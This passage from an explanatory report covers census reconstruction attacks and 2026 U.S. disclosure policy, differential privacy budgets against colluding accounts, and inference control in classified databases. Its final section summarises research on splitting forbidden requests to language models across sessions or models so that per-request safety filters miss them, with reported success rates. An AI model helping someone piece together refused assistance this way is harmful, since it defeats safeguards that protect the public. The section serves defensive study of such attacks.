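The middle column supports the critics. Someone who always guessed the most common combination would have been right more often than someone who used the reconstruction. The figure of 68.5 million is therefore not a measure of how much harm the tables did.

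Abowd and colleagues argue that the right test is whether the tables reveal something about a person that they wouldn't reveal if that person had not taken part. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing "White" is right nine times out of ten. For each of the nine White residents, the guess would be just as good if that person had never answered the census. The guess is wrong for the Asian resident, and the tables can reveal that person's race only because they include that person's own form.

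The last column of the table applies this test to people who differed from their block's most common combination, were the only resident of their sex and age group, and lived in a block where only one reconstruction was possible. The attack linked 587,000 of these people to a rebuilt record and got 560,000 right. Chance can't explain that result, since the better of the two guessing methods was right only about a fifth of the time.

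The 95.4% figure somewhat overstates a real attacker's accuracy, because it counts only entries that had the person in the correct block, and a real attacker couldn't tell which addresses were out of date. With the perfect list, the group contained 3.4 million people. The attack found a record for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 95.2% of those. Swapping had left no matching record for the rest, so it protected some of the people most at risk, but far from all.

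Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities, so results based on only one prove little. In a 2023 article, Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer added that reconstruction is not so easy and that rebuilding records is not the same as identifying people.

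The second of these points is sound, and it is why the Bureau's study measures the two separately. But the number of possible reconstructions is a poor measure of the doubt about any one person. If each of 1,000 blocks had two possible lists that differed only in one person's race, the whole area would have 2<sup>1,000</sup> reconstructions, a number with 302 digits. The doubt about a person depends on how much the lists differ, and for 97 million people they don't differ at all.

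Researchers outside the Bureau have also compared reconstruction with guessing. Penn Engineering's *U.S. Census Data Vulnerable to Attack Without Enhanced Privacy Measures* describes a 2023 attack by a team that included Dwork. Their method ranked the reconstructed records by how likely they were to be real and did better than guesses based only on knowledge of the general population.

People may or may not mind having their race revealed. Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration, and point out that other census tables cover facts people may care more about hiding, such as a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or more occupants than a lease allows. They did not try to reconstruct households, so how accurately an attacker could infer these facts remains untested.

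### Protection for the 2030 census

The Bureau protected the detailed 2020 tables with differential privacy, which adds noise according to a formal limit on what the output can reveal about any one person. To compare it with the alternatives, Abowd and colleagues ran the 2010 records through several systems and repeated the attack on the same group of unusual residents. With the 2020 system, the attacker was correct for 21.7% of the people they linked, about the same as random guessing. Swapping 5% of households instead left the attacker correct for 98.2%. Even swapping 50% left the figure at 76.4%, and it made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did.

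They also considered withholding risky figures, as the Bureau did in 1980. Those rules would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that people need to draw voting districts with about the same population.

The Census Bureau can no longer use noise or swapping in new products. On 4 June 2026 its parent department, the Department of Commerce, issued *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), an order that bans noise in all statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The two agencies must instead make figures coarser, for example by rounding or grouping ages, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) confirms that the ban extends to swapping and artificial records. The ban does not affect tables that are already public.

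A Commerce spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked, according to MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). Abowd, who has left the Bureau, told the same reporters that the 2030 redistricting data would need a complete redesign and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarser version unusable.

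Coarser figures can protect people if they are coarse enough. In Opoku and Banahene's simulations, light rounding barely slowed the attack. In the Alabama census block, people could be identified from the tables even though most of the tables grouped ages into ranges. The Bureau acknowledges that its remaining methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

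The Bureau has not yet settled on a design for 2030. It plans to publish a trial dataset in mid-2027 and use the public's comments to decide how to proceed. WVIA's *Warren demands Trump officials explain removing a ban on interference* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the administration proposed to stop using the census to produce data on race and ethnicity. That would remove the two characteristics the Bureau's attack inferred, but the tables could still reveal other facts.

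Opponents of differential privacy have also turned to Congress and the courts. The U.S. Congress' *Citizen Only Updated National Tally Act* (2025), a House bill from September 2025, would prohibit the Bureau from using differential privacy starting six months after enactment. America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued to have the 2020 results invalidated, arguing in part that differential privacy had shifted congressional seats between states. Georgetown CCF reports that courts dismissed the case twice and that the group asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to hear an appeal. The Bureau had added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets. Even Ruggles, who thinks the Bureau exaggerated the threat to privacy, says in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* that differential privacy could not have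 affected those totals.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and the new Congress meets in January. Congress could pass a law overturning the Commerce order, but the president could veto it. Talking Points Memo's *How a Democratic Congress Could Stop the Right-Wing Census Takeover* describes how Congress could instead attach conditions to the Bureau's funding, which the president could block only by vetoing a whole spending bill. A new administration could also revoke the order after January 2029, but the Bureau would then have little more than a year before the count.

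## Differential privacy and a budget that covers all askers

The Census Bureau's 2020 tables rely on a formal limit, ε (epsilon), a number that caps how much a system's output can depend on any one person's record. The cap holds whatever questions people ask and however they combine the answers. An operator using ε only has to add up the values used so far, while an auditor has to work out what a set of answers implies.

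### What ε limits

Take two databases, *x* and *y*, that are identical except that one contains a certain person's record and the other does not. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, define a randomised method *M* of answering questions as ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*y*) ∈ *S*].

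The condition also holds with *x* and *y* swapped, so adding or removing one record cannot change the probability of any output by more than a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so an output that has a 10% chance without the record has a 9% to 11% chance with it.

This limits what an asker can learn. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the insurer's newcomer is ill, and then receives counts of ill employees. In such counts a healthy person's record has the same effect as no record, so the definition compares exactly the two cases the asker wants to tell apart:

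| ε | Largest factor | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

The limits hold even if the asker knows every other record in the database. In the version of randomised response described earlier, a report of illness is three times as likely from an ill person as from a healthy one, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

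A useful system needs randomness to meet the definition. Without it, a system always gives the same answer for the same data. If its answers to some question differ between two databases, then changing the first database into the second one record at a time must change the answer at some step. An asker who knows all the other records at that step can tell from the answer which version of the changed record is real. Rounding alone, which the Commerce order prescribes in place of noise, therefore cannot provide differential privacy.

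### Noise for a count

The standard way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism. The system computes the true count and adds a random number *v* drawn with probability density

(ε/2) × e<sup>−ε|*v*|</sup>.

The density of the noise is highest at zero and falls by a factor of e for every 1/ε of distance on either side. This distance is its scale and also the average size of the error.

The insurer's counts show why this works. If the true count is 417 without the newcomer's illness and 418 with it, the probability densities of a noisy answer *z* in the two cases are proportional to e<sup>−ε|*z* − 417|</sup> and e<sup>−ε|*z* − 418|</sup>. The distances from *z* to 417 and to 418 never differ by more than 1, so the densities never differ by more than a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>.

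With ε = 0.1, the error averages 10 and exceeds 30 about 5% of the time. If the insurer adds this noise to both counts, their difference has a standard deviation of 20, which hides the gap of one.

The amount of noise doesn't depend on how many people are in the database. An error of 10 is 2% of the insurer's count and negligible in a count of four million, but it would make any statistic about the college of twelve people useless.

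Some sets of counts need no more noise on each count than a single count would. Dwork and Roth give the example of counting how many people in the 2010 census had each of 10,000 first names. Each person affects only one count because each has one first name. Adding noise of scale 1 to every count gives ε = 1 for the whole list, and with 95% probability no count is off by more than about 12.

### How the losses add up

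When the same person can affect several counts, each answer reveals a little more about that person. If the system answers two questions with independent noise, the probability of a given pair of answers is the product of their separate probabilities. One record can change these by factors of at most e<sup>ε₁</sup> and e<sup>ε₂</sup>, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e<sup>ε₁ + ε₂</sup>. Researchers call this adding of ε values basic composition, and the privacy budget is the largest total the operator will allow.

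An operator who wants to release 100 counts under a total ε of 1 can give each an ε of 0.01, which means noise of scale 100. That much noise would make the insurer's count of 417 too inaccurate to be useful, but it might be acceptable in national statistics, where counts are often much larger.

*Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) shows that simple addition can't be improved if the limit must hold for every possible output. Suppose one person belongs to all 100 groups and every noisy answer comes out above the true count. Each answer is then e<sup>0.01</sup> times as likely with that person's record as without it, and the 100 factors multiply to e. But this requires all 100 random numbers to be positive, which has probability 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>. Usually some answers are more likely with the record and others without it, so much of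 the evidence cancels.

To take advantage of this, the operator accepts a small probability δ (delta), which is roughly the chance that the limit ε fails. The definition adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Dwork and Roth warn that δ has to be far below 1/*n* for a database of *n* people, because a system could otherwise publish a few people's complete records and still meet the definition.

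With *k* answers that each have a privacy loss of at most ε₀, Steinke's version of the advanced composition theorem gives a total of

ε = *k*ε₀²/2 + ε₀ × √(2*k* ln(1/δ)).

When ε₀ is small, the second term dominates, and it grows with √*k* instead of *k*. For a total ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noise each count needs is:

| Number of counts | Noise scale by simple addition | Noise scale by advanced composition |
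|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 100 | 100 | 53 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 535 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,350 |

Simple addition is better for up to 28 counts. Beyond that, a hundred times as many counts need only ten times as much noise.

These figures match the √*n* threshold for reconstruction. In this example, a database of *n* people needs noise of about 5.35 × √*n* to answer *n* counts, and the efficient attacks on about *n* answers work when the errors are well below √*n*. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes this as a sharp transition, in which making the answers slightly less accurate turns a blatant privacy violation into strong protection. Steinke also proves that, for people with many independent characteristics, no differentially private method can answer *k* counts with errors that grow more slowly than √*k*. This limit holds until the errors are so large that the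 answers are useless anyway.

An operator can still make the budget last longer by releasing less. To find the most common of 1,000 illnesses, for example, the system can add noise of scale 1/ε to each count and release only the name of the illness with the highest noisy count, which uses a total of ε from the budget. Repeating a stored noisy answer uses none of the budget, because further processing of a released output can't weaken the privacy guarantee. Dwork and Roth explain that a single system that plans the noise for all its answers together can in some cases answer an exponential number of questions with noise only slightly above √*n*.

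### Ten accounts

Suppose the operator gives every account its own budget of 1. Each account can obtain its 100 counts with noise of scale 100, and in the operator's records, nobody has exceeded the limit. But a person with ten accounts can obtain 1,000 answers with a total ε of 10. At that ε, the guarantee allows a suspicion of 50% to become near certainty (see the table above).

The harm is easiest to see when an account asks directly how many of the people who joined on 1 March are ill. The true answer is 0 or 1. An account that uses its whole budget on this question gets the answer with noise of scale 1. If the asker guesses "ill" whenever the noisy answer is above 0.5, the guess is right 70% of the time. If ten accounts ask the same question and the asker averages the results, accuracy rises to about 87%, and with a hundred accounts it reaches 99.98%.

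If the ten accounts share one budget of 1, each can use 0.1 and gets an answer with noise of scale 10. Averaging their answers then gives the right guess only about 55% of the time, so asking once from a single account would work better. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* states the general rule that *k* colluding accounts are equivalent to one analyst with *k* times the query allowance.

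The budget therefore has to cover the data rather than each account. If the operator charges every answer to a single budget, it doesn't need to know who is colluding. The composition theorem limits what someone could learn from the complete list of answers. Any group of colluding users holds some part of that list, and discarding the other answers can't increase ε, so the group's ε can't be larger than the total. The same limit applies to one person with a thousand accounts, or to a stranger who reads all the published answers years later. It also holds when the group bases each question on earlier answers.

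### Dividing the budget among analysts

A shared budget needs a rule for how much each analyst can use. Fixed shares are fair, but they waste part of the budget if some analysts never use theirs. First come, first served lets one analyst use the whole budget.

*DProvDB* (2023) sets two limits, one on the privacy loss to each analyst and one on the total loss if all of them collude. The system is meant for analysts who are legally forbidden to share their answers, and the second limit protects people in the database if the analysts share them anyway. LinkedIn gives its own analysts and outside analysts different privacy budgets, according to *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

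Different budgets create a new difficulty when analysts ask the same question. Suppose an internal analyst may have an answer with ε = 1 and ten outside analysts may each have one with ε = 0.1. If the system draws fresh noise for each of them, the total comes to 2. Wang and colleagues keep the joint loss of any group down to the largest single ε in it, which here is 1, by deriving the less accurate answers from the more accurate one:

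1. Compute the count and add noise of scale 1. This is the internal analyst's answer.
2. Make a copy with extra noise, so that the total noise has scale 10. For Laplace noise there is a simple recipe: with probability 1/100 add nothing, and otherwise add fresh noise of scale 10.
3. Give this copy to all ten outside analysts.

The outside analysts all have the same answer, so they learn nothing by pooling. The internal analyst also learns nothing from the outside answer, because anyone with the internal answer could have produced it by adding random numbers. The combined privacy loss is 1 if the internal analyst takes part and 0.1 otherwise.

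Other researchers had already found such recipes for Laplace noise. Wang and colleagues extend the approach to more accurate kinds of noise, including one for whole numbers, and show that no suitable extra noise exists for another kind, the discrete Gaussian. Averaging weaker answers would also keep the total down, but the average of ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each has ten times the variance of one answer with an ε of 1.

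*Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) considers the same problem when trust changes over time. One of its examples is a patient who trusts the local hospital more than national ones but worries that the hospitals might share what they know. All these savings depend on the analysts wanting the same statistic, and if they ask different questions, the privacy losses still add up.

### When the budget runs out

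Once the budget is used up, the system has to stop answering everyone's questions about that data. A new budget is safe only for new data. Anyone who can open accounts freely can therefore use up the budget and shut everyone else out, much as one user of the college's pooled auditor could.

This problem will soon arise on a large scale in web browsers. The World Wide Web Consortium is developing a way for advertisers to measure whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something. Each browser keeps its user's history private and sends out encrypted reports, which a separate service combines into noisy totals. The accounting method comes from *Cookie Monster* (2024), which divides the history into periods such as weeks and gives each advertiser a separate budget for each period. The browser deducts from a period's budget only if the history for that period contains something relevant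 to the advertiser's question. This uses much less of the budget, because most people who see an advertisement never buy the product. *Cookie Monster* also proved that the budgets of colluding advertisers add up, and in some cases count double.

*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that giving each asker a separate budget fails even when nobody colludes. One reason is that answers influence later data. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop both adjust their bids for advertising space after seeing their noisy totals, and their bids decide which advertisement a reader sees next. The reader's new record then reflects what both shops learned. Someone who measures it can learn more about the reader than their own budget allows, and in the worst case the excess grows in proportion to the number of other askers.

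The other reason is that a refusal can leak information, as it can in query auditing. Suppose the system has an overall limit as well as separate budgets, and several askers send a follow-up question only if their first result is high. The overall limit is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so a newcomer whose question gets no answer learns something about the data. Both problems disappear if the guarantee covers all askers jointly, because the overall budget then accounts for every channel between them. Tholoniat and colleagues keep the separate budgets only to share out access.

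However, an overall budget is easy to exhaust because any website can request reports and domain names are cheap. In one of the paper's examples, the overall budget is 4 and each asker's is 0.5, so eight domains under one owner could use up a visitor's whole budget for the week. The browser then sends empty reports without indicating that the budget has run out, and honest shops get totals that are too low.

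*Big Bird* limits how much of the budget can be used for advertisements shown by any one site and for reports triggered by any one shop. It also limits how many new domains can start drawing on the budget after a single user action, such as a click. It doesn't cap the number of requests, because that would also restrict honest sites, most of whose requests use none of the budget. Under these limits, an attacker needs many real people to take many real actions, and gains little from extra domain names alone. The method doesn't protect honest sites that work with the attacker's domains, for example by showing their advertisements. The draft standard has adopted the method and includes a warning about the weakness of separate budgets.

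Keeping each asker's queries confidential from the others is a separate problem. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) presents a system in which analysts learn almost nothing from their answers about what another analyst has asked, even if they collude or register several accounts.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy doesn't limit what people could have learned about someone without that person's record, such as a guess based on the majority in their census block. Dwork and Roth give the example of a study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may raise his premium after reading the study, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his data.

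The limit also applies to one record at a time. For *k* people together it is *k*ε, so with ε = 1, a secret that appears in the records of all five members of a family has a limit of 5, or a factor of about 148. The limit grows in the same way when one person has several records. If a browser has a budget of 4 for each week's history, the limit for a habit that shows up every week could reach 40 after ten weeks.

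An operator also cannot take back facts that people already know. If the newcomer has told a colleague about the illness, adding noise will not make it secret again. Other organisations may also hold data about the same person, and their releases add to that person's total privacy loss even though no shared budget covers them. Dwork and Roth consider someone who appears in 10,000 databases over a lifetime. They calculate that each database could use a budget of only about 1/801 to keep the total within 1, except with a probability of e<sup>−32</sup>.

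The label "differentially private" means little without the value of ε, since a system can satisfy the definition with ε = 10 or even ε = 100. NIST's 2025 guidelines, written to help organisations judge such claims, give the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. No value of ε above zero supports that promise. At ε = 0.1, the answers can barely change an asker's suspicion about one person, while at ε = 10 the guarantee would permit answers that make the asker almost certain either way.

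## Inference from ordinary facts in classified databases

Differential privacy suits databases whose users want statistics. Many other databases have to supply exact facts about single people or things, and adding noise would make those facts useless. Users of these databases can uncover a secret without any arithmetic, by combining two ordinary facts with a rule they already know.

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in multilevel databases, which hold data at several levels of secrecy. Users can read an item only if their clearance is at least as high as the item's classification.

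### A secret salary in two tables

Yip (1998), in *A Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, describes a company that lets only users with confidential clearance see what each employee earns. With a few invented rows, its first table looks like this:

| Name (unclassified) | Job (unclassified) | Salary (confidential) |
|---|---|---|
| Reed | Clerk | $38K |
| Shaw | Engineer | $61K |
| Tate | Analyst | $52K |

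A second table lists what each job pays, and anyone may read it:

| Job (unclassified) | Salary (unclassified) |
|---|---|
| Clerk | $38K |
| Engineer | $61K |
| Analyst | $52K |

A user without clearance asks for Shaw's job and learns that Shaw is an engineer. The user then asks what engineers earn and gets $61K. If every job has one fixed salary, Shaw must earn $61K. The access control system allows both queries because neither reads the confidential column.

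The company is trying to hide only the link between Shaw's name and the figure of $61K. *On the Interaction of Functional and Inclusion Dependencies with Independence Atoms* (2021) gives a medical example, where the secret is that a patient called Jack had an angiogram (an examination of the blood vessels). Suppose the procedure for diagnosing a certain condition includes the same examinations for every patient. Anyone who learns that Jack is going through this procedure and that it includes an angiogram then knows the secret.

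### When only the collection is secret

Aggregation is a related problem in which each item is harmless but the collection is secret. *NCSC Technical Report*, a guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, gives an intelligence agency's telephone book as the traditional example. The entries are unclassified, but the whole book is classified. The agency could classify every entry too, but that would make everyday work harder, especially with outside organisations.

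In the salary example, a user can infer a third fact from two particular facts. With the telephone book, the risk depends on how many entries someone collects, so the natural defence is a limit on entries. Yip's system, for instance, can flag any user who has obtained more than 50 phone numbers from one department.

The agency has to decide what users could learn from the book before it can choose a sensible limit. A user who sees fifty entries learns little about the total number of staff, but those entries could include the agency's only expert on some subject. Ashby and colleagues report that some researchers consider such policies fundamentally unsound. Cooperating users can also get round the limit, as they can with other per-user limits.

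### Checking the design

A designer can look for dangerous combinations before anyone uses the database. Yip credits Morgenstern with the basic framework, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much knowing one item reduces uncertainty about another. In the company's tables, knowing a person's job removes all uncertainty about their salary.

Hinke turned the search into a graph problem. Each column becomes a point, and an arrow runs from one column to another if a value in the first determines the value in the second. Each path has the highest classification of any column on it. If two paths between the same points have different classifications, an inference may be possible. The company's tables contain two such paths from name to salary. The direct path in the first table is confidential, but the path through job and the pay table is unclassified.

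Thuraisingham instead used a network of concepts, with links for membership ("is a") and subsets ("a kind of"). Rules determine how one concept's classification affects others, and the analysis reports an inference if the result violates a stated security constraint.

The designer can then block the unclassified path by making the salary column in the pay table confidential. This also stops users without clearance from learning what an engineer earns, even if they never look up an employee. Su and Ozsoyoglu proved that finding the smallest set of columns to reclassify is NP-complete.

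Another option is to give users without clearance a false value as a cover story. In one of Yip's examples, the database shows them a salary of $45K for John, a legal consultant who actually earns $80K. But if they can see in another table that legal consultants earn $80K, the cover story fails.

Design-time analysis can also raise false alarms. Suppose one table links part-time employees to jobs and a second links jobs to dental allowances. Joining the tables would suggest that a part-time employee receives an allowance. If part-time employees don't receive it, that inference is false, and restricting the second table to prevent it would protect no secret.

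The analysis also misses inferences that depend on the particular records. Yip gives the example of three employees:

| Name | Home | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Robert | San Francisco | $45K |
| Phil | San Francisco | $50K |
| Jack | Palo Alto | $60K |

A second table lists homes and salaries without names. Home doesn't determine salary, because Robert and Phil live in the same city and earn different amounts. The graph therefore has no arrow from home to salary, and the analysis finds no danger. But anyone who knows that Jack is the only employee in Palo Alto can find his salary in the second table.

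### Checking the queries

To catch such cases, the system has to examine what users ask and what answers they get. Thuraisingham also worked on this approach and, in *Security checking in relational database management systems augmented with inference engines*, proposed extending a multilevel database with a program that draws logical conclusions.

Yip and Levitt, in *The Design and Implementation of a Data Level Database Inference Detection System*, built a prototype that compares each new query with the user's earlier ones. Their design has six rules, most of them about how sets of answers can contain, overlap or complement one another. The prototype applies five. One of Yip's examples shows how much four queries can reveal:

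| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Names of consultants in San Jose | John, Bill |
| Salaries of consultants in California | $50K, $60K, $70K |
| Names of consultants under 30 in San Jose or Austin | Bill, Cathy |
| Salaries of consultants under 30 in California or Texas | $60K, $65K |

San Jose is in California, so the second answer includes Bill's salary. Austin is in Texas, so the fourth answer must cover the same two people as the third, and it includes Bill's salary too. Only $60K appears in both lists of salaries, so Bill earns $60K, even though none of the answers pairs a name with a salary. Cathy therefore earns $65K, and John earns either $50K or $70K.

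Yip and Levitt's rules can find such combinations. The prototype omits one rule, which covers the fixed relationships that design-time analysis uses. Such a system can leave the company's pay table open to everyone and intervene only when a user has enough information to work out someone's salary.

This precision takes computing time. Yip tested the prototype on a 1990s workstation, using a table of 1,000 records and 500 random queries that each returned about 50 records. The prototype took an average of 8 seconds per query when the table had 40 columns and 2 seconds when it had 100, because queries on a wider table overlap less. The slowest run in any experiment averaged 38 seconds per query. A modern computer would be much faster, but the worst-case time grows exponentially with the number of queries. To save time, the prototype uses approximations that miss some inferences and raise some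 false alarms.

In the test with 40 columns, the queries retrieved 90% of the data, but a user could tie only 17% of the table's values to particular records. The amount of data a user retrieves is therefore a crude measure of what they can infer. Yip found that overlap between queries was a useful warning sign. Users could infer little when overlap was low, though high overlap sometimes produced a false alarm.

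*The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* (Chen, 2005) describes the same trade-off in the wider literature. Changing the database's design often classifies more data than necessary, while checking the queries and data keeps more of it available but takes much more computation.

### Estimating what a user believes

Someone who narrows Jack's salary down to either $60K or $61K has learned almost everything they wanted. Yip extended the system's policies to cover such close estimates, for example by setting a range around the true salary. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2017) goes further by limiting how strongly a user may believe each secret. A policy might require that the probability a certain researcher assigns to Carl having lung cancer stay below 50%.

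To apply this policy, the system Angerona needs a model of what the researcher believes at the start and how each answer changes those beliefs. In a simplified medical example, everyone has a 5% chance of developing cancer. Smoking adds 25 percentage points, and each parent with cancer adds 15. Carl and his father smoke, but his mother doesn't. Carl hasn't joined the researcher's study, but both his parents have, so she may normally see their diagnoses.

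The researcher knows who smokes and who Carl's parents are. Before she sees either parent's diagnosis, the model gives the father a 30% chance of having cancer and the mother a 5% chance. Her estimate for Carl then changes as follows:

| What she has learned about the parents | Carl's chance of cancer |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 35.25% |
| His mother has cancer | 49.5% |
| Both parents have cancer | 60% |

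The system can answer the question about the mother, because even a "yes" would keep the estimate just below 50%. It then has to refuse the question about the father, because a "yes" would raise the estimate to 60%. Like a simulatable auditor, it must refuse regardless of the true answer, so that the refusal doesn't reveal his diagnosis.

Guarnieri and colleagues point out that under a system that treated every family connection as certain proof, honest researchers could see a patient's diagnosis only if the patient's relatives had also joined the study, even when the diagnosis revealed almost nothing about those relatives.

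Angerona has been proved secure against any attacker whose beliefs its modelling language can describe. Calculating the probabilities is intractable in general, but for one class of models the time grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

The system gives each user one account and keeps a separate estimate of each user's beliefs, which assumes that users don't learn from one another's answers. Suppose one researcher asks only about Carl's mother and another only about his father. If both parents have cancer, the first researcher's estimate is 49.5% and the second's is 45.75%. Both are below the limit, so the system answers both questions. If the researchers then share what they learned, they arrive at 60%.

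### Users who work together

Yip and Levitt run their checks on the combined queries of users suspected of cooperating. Yip suggests looking for users who take turns asking questions. This works only if the operator already has a reason to connect the accounts.

Chen and Chu (2008), in *Protection of Database Security via Collaborative Inference Detection*, treat cooperation between users as a matter of degree. Their system models how facts are connected as a network of probabilities and uses each user's past queries to calculate how confidently that user could infer a secret. Lachat, Rehn-Sonigo and Bennani, in *Towards an inference detection system against multi-database attacks*, illustrate the system with an example in which the secret is an airport's capacity for take-offs and landings. A user who knows that a certain large aircraft can land there, and what kind of runway it needs, can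 infer with 58.3% confidence that the capacity is large. Learning that the airport also has a large parking area would raise this to 71.5%, above the 70% limit, so the system should refuse to reveal the size of the parking area.

Suppose one user knows about the aircraft and another asks about the parking area. The system should treat them as one person and refuse if they share everything, but it can answer if they never communicate. Chen and Chu's model for cases in between considers the order of the users' queries and how closely they collaborate on the task. Kamakshi's *Protection of Database Security VIA Collaborative Inference Detection*, whose abstract closely matches Chen and Chu's, reports that experiments identified three main influences on collaboration: how authoritative the information is, how faithfully users pass it on, and how honest they are with one another.

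This approach could refuse fewer harmless queries than pooling everyone's history. But the operator must know which users might cooperate and estimate how well. Underestimating their cooperation leaks secrets, and overestimating it denies honest users answers they should get. The operator has no basis for an estimate when two accounts appear to belong to strangers.

### Knowledge from outside the database

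Lachat and colleagues point out that Chen and Chu's system also misses attacks in which a user gets some of the facts from an outside source. For example, a travel company might combine a person's data from a railway's database and an airline's. The researchers propose linking the probability networks of several databases, so that learning a fact in one also updates the estimates for the others. The scheme would require every database owner to join, and it assumes that the companies using the data don't collude. It would still miss facts that are in none of the databases.

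Each of these defences depends on someone writing down what an attacker might know. Ashby and colleagues note that people draw inferences from common sense and specialist knowledge, among other things, but that Denning and many other researchers consider only information in the database. Yip does the same, though the operator can add tables of outside facts. In one of Yip's examples, the fact that a flight carries bombs is secret, but a user knows that cargo of more than 10 tons probably consists of bombs. The system must contain that rule to recognise that the cargo's weight needs protection too.

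A probabilistic model has the same limitation here as in query auditing. If the researcher in the cancer example knows that Carl once worked with asbestos, but the model doesn't include this, the proof of security doesn't cover her.

The rule that an inference control system lacks can be ordinary professional knowledge. *Inference Attacks and Control on Database Structures* (Turkanović, Welzer Družovec and Hölbl, 2015) retells the fictional case of Jane Smith, who pays for a genetic test herself and asks her doctor not to tell her health insurer about it. The test shows a high risk of breast cancer, so the doctor schedules a mammogram every six months and the insurer receives the bills. The insurer infers her risk from the frequent screening and cancels her insurance, although the bills contain no genetic information. An inference control system could have flagged the bills only if it already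 had a rule linking a mammogram every six months to a high risk of breast cancer.

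## Forbidden requests to language models split across sessions

The attacks on databases piece together a fact, but someone who uses a language model can piece together the ability to do something that the service would refuse to help with. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a harmless project. A person who wants to build a robot asks about battery chemistry in one session, motor torque in another and sensor calibration in a third. The questions are not rewordings of one another, but the person can combine the answers into one design. In a decomposition attack, the attacker does the same for a project that the service forbids, combining the answers somewhere else.

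A stateless filter judges each request or conversation alone, so it receives only, for example, a question about batteries that other people ask for legitimate reasons. If the filter refuses the question, it turns honest users away, and if it allows the question, the attacker gets one piece of the forbidden answer. Sun and colleagues point out that a better classifier of single requests can't resolve this dilemma.

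In a decomposition attack, the service never produces the forbidden answer, so a filter on the model's output cannot catch the attack by recognising that answer. Such a filter can catch a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce an answer that it should refuse.

### Unsafe help as leaked information

The idea of treating unsafe help as a leak comes from Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They measure how much an attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question rises. If the attacker gives that answer a probability of *p* beforehand and *p*′ afterwards, the leakage is

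*p*′ × log(*p*′/*p*).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% counts as about 2. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold but counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still has almost no idea what the answer is.

Glukhov and colleagues tested splitting on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that a safety filter had flagged. A small attacking model questioned a larger model, and the same filter checked all of the larger model's inputs and outputs. With one of the two attacking models, splitting the biology questions leaked 0.95 on average, compared with 0.43 for an established automated jailbreak. The filter raised 0.34 flags per split attack and 1.15 per jailbreak. In chemistry, with the same attacking model, splitting leaked 0.48 and the jailbreak leaked 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance.

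The measure can be used to set a limit much like a privacy budget. If no single answer can leak more than ε, *k* answers given in separate sessions leak at most *k*ε in total, plus a term for any dependence between the answers. Glukhov and colleagues propose enforcing the limit with a form of randomised response, in which the service gives the model's real answer with some probability and a blank otherwise.

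This can make a service much less useful. Suppose a service allows a total leakage of 1 over 20 independent answers, so each may leak 0.05. If the most revealing answer would leak 2, the service can give a real answer only 0.05/2 of the time, or once in 40 requests. Honest users who ask about the same subject also get blanks for the other 39. Glukhov and colleagues also proved that, under any mechanism that keeps leakage below ε, an honest user can learn much from an answer only if their question differs enough from the forbidden one, or if the answer makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. Calculating leakage also requires assumptions about what attackers already believe, as in probabilistic query auditing.

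### Combinations of models

An attacker can also collect pieces from more than one model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, paired strong models that refuse harmful requests with weaker ones that often comply but lack skill. One test had 300 tasks, each to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, completed none of them alone. Llama 2 70B, a weaker one, completed 2%, or 3.3% when it handled all the parts of a split task itself. The two models together completed 43%.

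GPT-4 graded these results. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Mixtral 8x7B completed 25% of the tasks alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus. Jones and colleagues concluded that developers who test each model separately will miss some of the risk, because a model that never produces a harmful output can still contribute to harm.

Later work has extended these tests to agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful tasks into an average of six pieces each. Three safety filters that judged each piece separately labelled about 97% of the pieces benign. That label may well be correct for a piece by itself, so improving the filters won't help much.

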